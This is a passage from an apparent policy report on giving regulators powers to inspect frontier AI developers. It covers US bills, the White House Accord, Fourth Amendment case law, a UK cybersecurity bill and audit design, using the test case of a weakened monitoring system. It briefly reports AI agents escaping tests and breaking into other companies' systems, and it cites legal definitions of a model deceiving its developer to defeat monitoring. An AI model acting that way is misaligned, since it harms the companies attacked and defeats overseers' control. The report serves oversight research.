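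The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. The draft would have required every large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by CAISI (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). It would also have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce to oversee evaluations of AI systems (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Penalties could have reached $1 million per violation per day, well above the limits in state law (IAPP, *A view from DC*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal commentator Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would have overridden many state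 laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as a bill on 23 July. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could have demanded a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify the order, and then gone to the federal courts in Washington. Each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would have been crimes, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026). The bill would have barred other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on the same grounds. That might have prevented a repeat of June 2026, when the government's restrictions on foreign users led Anthropic to take two models offline.

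The July bill would still have blocked new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. Trahan has since revised it so that stronger state laws would survive. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the same week the SAFE AI Act draft appeared. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organisations would do the checking. Approval gives a regulator much of the leverage that bank and nuclear supervisors get from licences, since the company has to satisfy the regulator before earning money from the model. But the company's staff may already have used the model for months by then.

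The draft SAFE AI Act would address that gap by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require people to supervise the work. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency orders and describe their plan as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

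| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models | Advanced models | Frontier models |
| Trigger | Continuing duties on developers | Release | Internal use or release |
| Who examines the model | Private verification organisations | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Main sanctions | Blocking a model; in the July version, up to $10 million per violation per day | Refusing approval | Blocking a model; civil penalties; liability for a model's unintended actions against others |
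| Status in early December 2026 | Revised by Trahan, without a Republican co-leader | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE evaluators' job as testing models. An evaluator with a desk in the building would have many chances to hear about an ignored warning, but that would not give the evaluator a right to read the messages about it. Resident inspectors at reactors can rely on separate rules about records and private conversations with workers. Private verification organisations would need similar rules if Congress wanted them to investigate managers' decisions as well as test models and check paperwork.

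None of the proposals is likely to pass quickly. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control set out in the two-page document. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent outside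 auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that managers fix any problems.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a board committee meeting by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

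Each company hires its own auditor. The published terms give the auditor a task but no right of access to particular records, systems or staff, so that access will depend on its contract. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the Accord does not require the company to show the report to the government. SB 1047 would have required companies to give auditors unredacted material and the attorney general a full copy of the audit report.

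The arrangement at least gives someone outside management a reason to ask about weak controls, and board members who receive a bad report may fear being sued if they ignore it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies still select the vendors that conduct outside checks on AI safety.

A company that missed the deadlines or refused to give its auditor a document would commit no offence under the Accord. Trump called the commitments morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The FTC could still treat a company's statement as deceptive if it told customers that an auditor had checked its controls when no auditor had. The FTC could also use its power to demand special reports to find out whether companies had done what they promised. Its chairman helps to lead the task force that oversees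 the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

### When an inspector needs a warrant

Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has applied the Fourth Amendment to routine safety inspections as well as police searches. In See v. City of Seattle (1967), Norman See refused to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The court ruled for See, because a business has privacy rights in the parts of its premises that are closed to the public. It added that it was not questioning licensing schemes that require inspection "prior to operating a business or marketing a product". An inspection before an AI model's release would fit that description better than a surprise visit months afterwards.

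In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the owner of an Idaho electrical and plumbing firm turned away a federal workplace safety inspector because nobody had complained about the firm. The law authorised inspections without mentioning warrants, and the court held this unconstitutional. But it made warrants easy to get. An inspector does not need evidence of a violation if the agency chose the business under a general, neutral plan. An AI regulator could satisfy this by planning to inspect every frontier developer once a year. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company first, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

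Section 705 of the Defense Production Act probably has the same limit. It mentions inspecting premises, but if a developer refused entry, an official would be unwise to go in without a warrant.

The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. New York v. Burger (1987) concerned a police inspection of Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law against car theft. Burger had neither a licence nor the required record of his vehicles, and the officers found stolen vehicles. The court upheld the search and set three conditions for such laws. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and surprise or frequent inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work. The law must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, making clear to owners what to expect and limiting when, where and how inspectors may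 search.

City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) narrowed this exception. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The court held that the owner must first have a chance to challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge. If an officer suspects that the owner will alter the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing. The equivalent for an AI company's messages and logs would be an order to preserve them while a court considers the demand.

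The Constitution otherwise places few limits on demands for documents. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the FTC ordered salt producers to report on whether they were obeying an earlier order. The court said an agency may check on a company's conduct even out of "nothing more than official curiosity". The agency must have authority over the subject, the demand must be clear enough, and the information must be reasonably relevant. Congress could therefore give an AI regulator a wide information power without much constitutional risk, provided companies could go to court before paying a penalty.

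Using private auditors would not necessarily avoid these limits. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. An auditor legally required to search a developer's offices might likewise count as the government's agent.

### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

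In Patel the court counted only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, although they needed licences, paid special taxes and had to meet sanitary rules. Frontier developers have lighter duties than hotels, since SB 53 makes them publish and report but no American law requires a licence to train a model. The court has also often relied on an industry's long history of government supervision, reasoning that people who enter such a business accept inspections, but someone who founded an AI company in 2015 could not have expected them.

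Donovan v. Dewey (1981) offers a good answer to the argument from history. The court upheld warrantless mine inspections and warned that relying only on the age of a regulatory scheme would produce absurd results. It gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry whose dangers could justify such inspections. The majority in Patel also stressed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. Developers that warn about catastrophic risks from their own models would find it awkward to argue that AI poses no such risk.

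A court would probably not treat AI development as closely regulated today, because the exception requires detailed regulation and danger alone is not enough. That could change if Congress adopted a licensing law like the MONITOR Act with clear limits on inspectors. Even then, the law might not meet Burger's second condition, since a judge could ask why an inspector could not get a warrant the same day.

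The exception matters most for the SAFE AI Act draft. A warrant suits a single visit, but a government evaluator who works in the building every day would need longer-lasting authority. Congress could make the evaluator's access a condition of permission to deploy a model, and *See* gives some support for such inspections. A developer might argue that this condition forces it to give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business. Clear limits on where evaluators could go and what they could examine would make the law more likely to survive a court challenge.

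### Trade secrets

Developers also have commercial reasons to resist inspections. A rival that learned how a company trained its best model could save years of work, and model weights would be valuable to a foreign government. Officials who learn these secrets may later take jobs in the industry, and government computers are not always secure. In 2015 the federal Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 21 million people.

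The law already handles some of these risks. Section 705 makes it a crime for an official to wrongly disclose confidential information that the government collected under it, and another federal statute protects trade secrets more generally. Trade secrets are not absolutely protected from a subpoena, and courts regularly order companies to hand them over on terms that restrict who may read them and how those readers may use them.

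Congress would have to be more careful if it wanted officials to publish what inspectors found. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government disclosing its safety data and using it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that the data was property and that the company might be owed compensation for data submitted under an explicit promise of secrecy. It was owed nothing for data it submitted after the law had set out how officials might use the information. An AI law should therefore specify in advance what information officials may publish or share, and with whom.

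None of this removes the risk that model weights will be stolen. The risk would be considerably lower if evaluators worked on the company's own secure systems and took no copies of the weights away. But the company might then be able to watch what they tested, which the European Commission's rules try to prevent.

### The test case in California

If the developer in the test case is headquartered in San Francisco, an official who hears about the weakened monitoring system today has to start with the company's published framework. SB 53 requires the framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight. California's attorney general could investigate a breach if the company promised to keep a particular monitoring system running and then weakened it, but might have nothing to investigate if the company promised only "appropriate monitoring".

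The company would probably not have to report what happened as a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition covers a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, but not an employee changing the monitoring system's settings.

The attorney general could subpoena the messages, minutes and logs if there were grounds for an investigation. The company could ask a court to limit the demand, but under Morton Salt the court would probably enforce a focused subpoena. The attorney general could also summon the engineers to testify. They could bring lawyers and refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but the company itself has no right against self-incrimination. An engineer who believed that the change had created a catastrophic danger could go to the attorney general first, and SB 53 would protect that engineer against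 retaliation.

SB 53 would not let the attorney general enter the office or insist on running experiments on the model. CAISI might already have the model under its voluntary agreement with the company, but it could not require the engineers to explain the change. The outside auditor the company has promised to hire might examine the monitoring system in 2027, if its contract allows.

Under the SAFE AI Act draft, a government evaluator would work at the company and test the model before staff used it and again before release. If the evaluator noticed that the monitoring system had become worse, the Commerce Secretary could block the release without proving that the company had broken a promise in its framework. The evaluator could still miss the change if someone weakened the system after the last test. A duty to report changes to safeguards would help, as would an express right to see the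 engineers' messages and speak to them privately.

Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028. The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but until the evaluators arrived, the Secretary would have to learn about the weakened monitor from the company or from someone willing to report it.

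## British plans for statutory powers over AI developers

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised legislation on the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. By December 2026 it had not published a bill devoted to AI. Instead, ministers had proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let officials inspect AI companies, including those based abroad, and test their models. A developer could be covered if a British electricity or water company relied on its model.

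### Two years without an AI bill

The government made the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws at the start of a parliamentary session. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave more detail that November. He thought the voluntary agreements on testing were working, but he wanted a law within a year to make them binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers.

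In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration, and worried that it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June Kyle was planning a larger bill that would also cover copyright, and this change delayed the legislation until the next session. That session opened in May 2026 with another King's Speech, and a commentator in SecurityBrief UK listed a standalone AI bill among the speech's omissions. When peers asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister pointed to AISI's work and to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

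The government's position shifted after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies' systems that summer. In early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). Members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, including what Kelly (2026) called a kill switch in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

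On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government should not leave it to AI developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their products. That is the main argument for compulsory testing, but Narayan did not propose such testing. He promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal with AI, for example by having organisations report near misses. He also announced plans for how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

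Ministers' main reason for delay was that a British law might drive away American companies or annoy the American government. That argument is weaker now than it was in 2025, because delay did not guarantee access to new models. AISI lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 although Britain had passed no such law. But AISI regained access through negotiation, and a minister could reasonably fear that an unwelcome law would have made those talks harder.

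### Inspection powers in the 2018 Regulations

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which already give officials most of the powers in the test case, though mainly over other kinds of company. The Regulations implemented an EU directive and stayed in force after Britain left the EU. They require operators of essential services in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure to protect the computer systems those services depend on. They also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. Each sector has its own regulator.

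Under regulation 15, a regulator can demand information to judge whether an organisation's systems are secure or whether it has broken the rules. The regulator must give reasons and set a deadline.

Regulation 16 lets an inspector enter business premises at a reasonable time if a visit may help the inspection. The inspector may copy or remove documents, take statements, and run tests or tell the organisation to run them. The organisation must give the inspector access to anyone who may have relevant information. The inspector can also forbid the organisation to alter or delete relevant material, including material stored remotely. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission no express power of this kind over AI developers.

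The regulator can carry out the inspection itself, appoint someone else to do it, or make the organisation appoint a person the regulator approves. It can also make the organisation pay for the inspection. These powers resemble the skilled person reports that financial regulators use, and carry the same risk that the organisation picks a lenient reviewer.

An inspection must concern compliance with the Regulations, which cover the security of computer systems, not AI safety in general. An organisation that obstructs an inspector faces a civil penalty, not criminal prosecution, and the highest penalty under the Regulations is £17 million. The duty to cooperate falls on the organisation, and the Regulations do not state clearly whether an individual employee must answer questions. They also do not protect employees from later use of their answers. The same is true of the Care Quality Commission's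 powers over hospital staff.

It is unclear how far the Regulations apply to AI companies. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet might count as a cloud computing service, but those who drafted the Regulations in 2018 were thinking of rented storage and computing power. In the summer of 2026, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on technology, used an amendment to ask whether the digital services covered by the Regulations include generative AI models and agents (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

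### Whom the Bill would add

The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Explanatory Notes* (2025). It had no plan to use the Bill for AI until much later. The Bill would bring large data centres under the Regulations, along with companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances. It would also add large and medium managed service providers, which run other organisations' computer systems. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in July 2026 that these providers "have deep access into their customers' systems" and are therefore attractive targets. An AI agent that repairs software for a hospital may have equally deep access.

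The Bill would also create a category of "critical suppliers", which is the most likely route to a frontier developer. Under the Bill as introduced, a regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if three conditions held:

- the company supplies goods or services directly to a regulated organisation;
- it relies on computer systems to do so;
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service badly enough to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life.

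The word "directly" could exclude many developers. OpenAI is a direct supplier to an electricity company that signs a contract with it, but not to one that buys a maintenance tool from a software firm using OpenAI's model. An amendment paper from UK Parliament shows that some peers wanted clause 12, which deals with critical suppliers, to cover dependencies beyond an organisation's immediate contractors.

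Regulated organisations would have to report more incidents, and report them faster. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Organisations would have to report a significant security breach even if it had not yet interrupted any service. That would include an AI agent getting into a water company's network without doing damage.

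### The clause of October 2026

The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a wider description. The government would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms. It could also require developers to test their own models, and could sanction companies that did not comply. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier, wherever the developer was based.

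Tests run by officials would produce different evidence from tests run by developers. AISI already runs tests when companies let it, and a legal power would allow it or another body to do so without their permission. Requiring developers to run the tests would cost the government less, but the developer's staff would then carry out the experiment and write up the result, and officials would need to see the raw results and logs to check it.

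Smith thinks the clause could also cover a company that builds on an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. It is hard to see how this would work, because the developer may not know that the British company exists, has probably received no money from it, and cannot take the model back. A Chinese developer with no British office could ignore the inspector without losing any sales. Imposing duties on the British company that chose to use the open-weight model would be more practical.

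Ministers intend to consult the industry and then fill in the details through secondary legislation, meaning regulations they make under powers in an Act. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by the law firm Travers Smith, points out that much of the original Bill works in the same way. An inspector may therefore have to wait for regulations before inspecting a developer, even after the Bill becomes law.

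Those regulations may also determine the size of the sanctions. The Bill as introduced would raise the maximum penalty for the most serious breaches of the 2018 Regulations to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If ministers applied that maximum to AI developers, it would exceed the 3 per cent that the European Commission can impose under the AI Act.

Another set of government amendments, published in August, could put pressure on a developer that refused to cooperate. A senior minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, restrict their use of its products, or remove equipment already installed. The government adapted these powers from those it had used against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers would not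 have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order. However, they would need national security grounds, and a developer's refusal to hand over meeting minutes might not be enough.

Such secrecy might be appropriate for dealing with a hostile equipment maker, but it would work badly as a way to enforce inspections. Ministers would have to tell the developer about the threat, because a developer that does not know why its customers have left has no reason to open its files.

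### Who should hold the powers

In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for much more than the clause provides. Its report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of a legal power to obtain access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. The report also finds that Britain has no power to stop a deployment, no duty on companies to report incidents, and too little control over how developers use models internally before release.

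The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release" and leaves nobody able to act if officials and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wanted the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Its report suggests both targeted rules and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. An inspector could enforce that duty even if no specific rule covered a monitoring system.

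Narayan also mentioned verification in October, but only wanted to explore how Britain's expertise in computer hardware could help to check claims about how companies develop and run AI systems. Hardware might one day confirm how much computing power a company used to train a model, but it could not show whether a manager had read an engineer's warning.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, proposed in July 2026 that a regulator should be able to compel access. Like the committee, the institute would keep that regulator separate from AISI. The committee attributes AISI's success to cooperation from companies and access to talented staff, and wants to protect both. Companies would probably be less open with AISI if it could fine them. A separate regulator would also find it easier to criticise a company that ministers were trying to attract to Britain.

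Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, preferred to strengthen AISI itself. A UK Parliament list of amendments includes his proposed new clause, headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". The case for his approach is that a new regulator would have to compete with AISI for the same few specialists. If the regulator borrowed AISI's staff for compulsory tests, companies might become guarded with AISI anyway.

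The Bill's existing structure could create a third arrangement, in which the regulators for energy, water and other sectors each deal with their own sector's AI suppliers. A water regulator knows what would happen if a treatment plant failed but is unlikely to know how to test a frontier model. Several regulators might also inspect the same developer over the same model and reach different conclusions.

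### Scrutiny, dependence and delayed releases

Smith's first complaint is that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments in the Lords, a few days before the debate. She predicted that Monday 26 October would be the only real chance for either House to examine it. The Commons did consider the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but at that stage MPs usually have a few hours to debate all the amendments and can no longer call witnesses, as they could earlier in the Bill's passage. Peers are due to consider the Commons' own amendments on 7 December.

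Parliament will also examine the later regulations, but it can normally only accept or reject them. A Lords committee that reviews ministers' powers had already objected to a provision elsewhere in the Bill that would have let the technology secretary change by regulation what official reports on the regime must cover. A power to enter a company's offices deserves closer attention than a power over the contents of reports. Ministers used a bill that was already before Parliament because the summer's incidents were urgent, but that urgency is no reason to leave the basic limits on inspectors to regulations.

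Smith also objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and has no general-purpose model developer of its own. (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.) She gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools in October to find a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language most websites use. If inspections led developers to hold back their best models, British organisations could be slower than attackers to find such flaws.

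This dependence is also the best argument for the clause. If a hospital or a power station cannot work without a foreign model, the government has a strong interest in knowing how the developer handles warnings about it. But dependence weakens the threat behind the inspection, because ministers will hesitate to ban a product that essential services need. Similarly, according to the headline of Kelly's article on the proposed kill switch, the switch solves only half the problem unless British firms also rely less on foreign technology.

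Smith's evidence on delays comes from a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Using US releases as the baseline, the study found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames "regulatory friction". The higher EU figure is consistent with that, because the EU has had an AI Act since 2024 and Britain has no equivalent.

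But the British figure cannot measure the effect of an AI inspection law, because Britain had no such law. Data protection rules, commercial priorities and American policy could all delay a release in Britain. The percentages also count a delay of a few days the same as a model that never arrived. If the clause raised Britain's figure to the EU's, four more releases in every hundred would be late or missing. How serious that is depends on which releases are affected. Losing early use of the best model for finding software flaws would matter far more than waiting for a minor update.

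### The test case under the clause

Suppose the Bill has become law and ministers have made regulations that give inspectors of AI developers the same powers as those in regulation 16. The developer with the weakened monitoring system has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in London. A British electricity company uses the developer's agents under a direct contract.

The inspector could act only if the law covered the developer. Under the Bill's ordinary procedure, a regulator that proposes to designate a company as a critical supplier must notify the company and consider its reply. If a regulator had not completed these steps before the warning arrived, they would give the developer time to prepare, and perhaps to delete messages.

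An inspector could enter a designated developer's London office but not its San Francisco office. The inspector could also order the company to preserve and then produce engineers' messages, meeting minutes and logs, even if it kept them on American servers. A company with British staff and customers would have good reason to obey, unless the American government told it not to.

The company would have to make its engineers available, and the inspector could take statements from them. An engineer in California could probably decline without penalty. An engineer in London would be easier to reach, but she would still need to know whether she had to answer and whether her answers could be used against her.

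The inspector could test the model and the monitor, or make the company test them, but the inspection would have to concern the security of the systems behind an essential service. If the monitor was meant to catch agents that break into computers, the connection to the electricity company is clear. If it was meant to catch requests for help with biological weapons, the company could argue that the change, however dangerous, had nothing to do with the electricity supply.

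If the inspector found that the monitor was too weak, the regulator could issue an enforcement notice requiring the developer to correct the failure. In an extreme case a minister could order the electricity company to stop using the model. Neither step would clearly prevent the developer from releasing the model to everyone else. The law also applies to a developer only once it supplies one of Britain's essential services, so a developer without such customers could train a model, use it internally and release it before any inspector had a right to ask about the monitor.

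## How an inspection power for AI developers could be designed

The British clause would reach a developer only through its customers. Researchers have proposed letting outsiders examine how the developer itself works. Most have in mind private auditors invited by the company, but an official with legal powers would need much the same access.

### From testing models to examining companies

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors miss too much if they have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. They wanted auditors to study the model's internal workings and see documents about how the company built and tested it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treated black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it shows how the actual system behaves,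 and asked when an auditor needs more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) compared three levels of access to a model. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence but also more chances to learn trade secrets.

Researchers have also studied how to audit whole companies rather than single models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about its developer. The company may use a riskier model internally, or change a monitoring threshold after the auditors leave, much as in the test case. They propose four levels of audit, with higher levels giving outsiders more confidence in the result. Their cost estimates are very rough.

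| Level | Duration | Access to people and records | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Key staff; limited documents about one system | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Staff from several teams; safety documents, decision records and past incidents | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | All relevant staff; continuous access to internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
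| 4 | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Neither level would reliably uncover the ignored warning in the test case, because auditors get full access to internal messages only at level 3. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. But much of the difficulty is proving that a company has not hidden a training run, while reading messages requires no new technology. An inspector with an information power could therefore demand the messages now and use level 2 methods to test the model.

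*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers the narrower task of checking whether a company follows its own published safety framework. Vague promises make this difficult, because a reviewer has to turn a promise to keep a safety assessment accurate, for example, into specific checks, such as whether the company has named two people to update it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would go further by having the government set minimum standards for the frameworks. Government examiners would then check that each framework met the standards and that the company followed it.

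### Which companies and which sites

A law can apply to particular models or to the companies that build them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favours covering large developers. That suits inspection, because managers who ignore a warning about one model will probably make decisions about the next.

The law then has to define a large developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company can check its own records to see whether it meets this test, which leaves less room to argue with an inspector. But the computing threshold will become outdated as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, so the regulator would have to review it. Brundage and colleagues instead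 define frontier AI as models no more than a year behind the best. This definition is more closely tied to the danger, but someone has to measure each model's performance before it can be applied.

Covered companies should also have to register. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a regulator cannot request material from a developer if it does not know the developer is covered. California's SB 53 has no registration requirement, so officials must identify covered companies themselves.

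The power should cover a company's records and systems wherever they are, as well as its offices. Inspectors would seldom need to enter the home of an engineer who works remotely if they could examine her work accounts and interview her by video. A developer that uses a rented data centre may have no right to let inspectors in, so the law would have to separately require the cloud company to admit them and hand over records of how much computing the developer used. Those records would give inspectors an independent check on the developer's claims, of the kind that Madoff's examiners never obtained.

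According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), visits to data centres are possible today but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors also cannot tell what chips are calculating by looking at them. Usage records would be more useful than a visit for most investigations.

### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that this internal use appeared to be ungoverned. Outsiders who use a public model can report problems with it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that regulators cannot independently find out which internal models exist or what staff do with them.

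The simplest remedy is to define deployment to include internal use, as Americans for Responsible Innovation does. The group would also require quarterly confidential reports on how far AI is automating the company's research, and a report of any major change within four business days. In its *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of the blueprint in operation, the developer notifies the government 45 days before staff start using a new model, and government specialists then have 30 days to test it. Examiners based at the company also make their own estimates of the figures in each quarterly report, so that a large discrepancy would prompt questions.

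A fixed waiting period before every internal use could be a heavy burden, since companies save many versions of a model during training and staff try them out constantly. The law could apply the waiting period only to models substantially more capable than the last one tested, and require only a register of the others, so that inspectors would at least know what to ask for.

### Messages, logs and board papers

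Homewood and colleagues rate the sources a reviewer might use by confidentiality, with board minutes and staff interviews in the middle and message threads, system logs and monitoring tools at the top. Their least demanding review uses only high-level sources such as organisation charts and board minutes, which would probably not have revealed the engineers' warnings. The records that matter most in the test case are therefore among those a company is most reluctant to share voluntarily.

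A law should name these records expressly. "Any documents", the phrase in the hospital regulator's statute, probably covers chat messages, but a developer could dispute whether it covers experiment logs or an earlier version of the monitoring software. The power should also cover material that AI agents wrote, since agents now do much of the work at these companies.

An inspector can only obtain records that exist, so developers should have to record who approved each release, what evidence they considered and who objected. They should also record every significant change to a safeguard, the reason for it and how well the safeguard worked before and after. An inspector could then discover the weakened monitor without a tip-off.

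The law must also specify how long companies keep their records. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an EU rule that requires organisations using high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would be too short for developers. In December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's answers about an incident the company had disclosed in July. Keeping every log of a model that millions of people use would be expensive and intrude on their privacy, so the longest period should apply to records of safety tests, internal use and incidents. An inspector also needs the power to order a company to preserve other material as soon as an inquiry begins.

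### Interviews and non-disclosure agreements

Employees may hold back in a private interview because they fear retaliation or expect nothing to change. Homewood and colleagues add that staff may worry that speaking to a reviewer would breach a confidentiality agreement, or may have a financial interest in a model's release. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which gives an engineer a reason to keep quiet about a problem that could delay a valuable product.

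A private contract does not generally excuse someone from answering a lawful official demand, but an engineer may not know this or may not want to test it in court. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former staff who criticised the company could lose equity they had already earned. American nuclear rules forbid employment terms that would discourage workers from giving information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI legislation could copy that rule and extend it to contractors and former employees.

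The law should also settle questions that the hospital regulator's powers leave open. It should state that staff must answer, and that no one may use their answers against them except in a prosecution for lying. Staff should be able to bring a companion, and the inspector should be able to exclude the company's lawyer when having the lawyer there would make staff less candid. Inspectors can reduce the risk of retaliation by interviewing everyone on a team, so that managers cannot tell who raised the problem.

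### Notice

Brundage and colleagues propose short-notice and unannounced inspections only at level 4, where auditors look for deliberate deception. That makes sense for private auditors, who need an invitation. But official inspectors of British workplaces and hospitals can arrive unannounced without suspecting deceit. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that EU authorities responsible for AI systems can also make unannounced visits.

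How much notice inspectors should give depends on the task. A serious test of a model needs accounts, computing power and help from the company's engineers, so arriving unannounced would mostly waste the inspectors' time. When inspectors want messages, they should order the company to preserve them before revealing the subject of the inquiry. Unannounced visits work best for checking how staff actually use the monitoring system, though in the United States they would probably require a warrant.

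### Penalties

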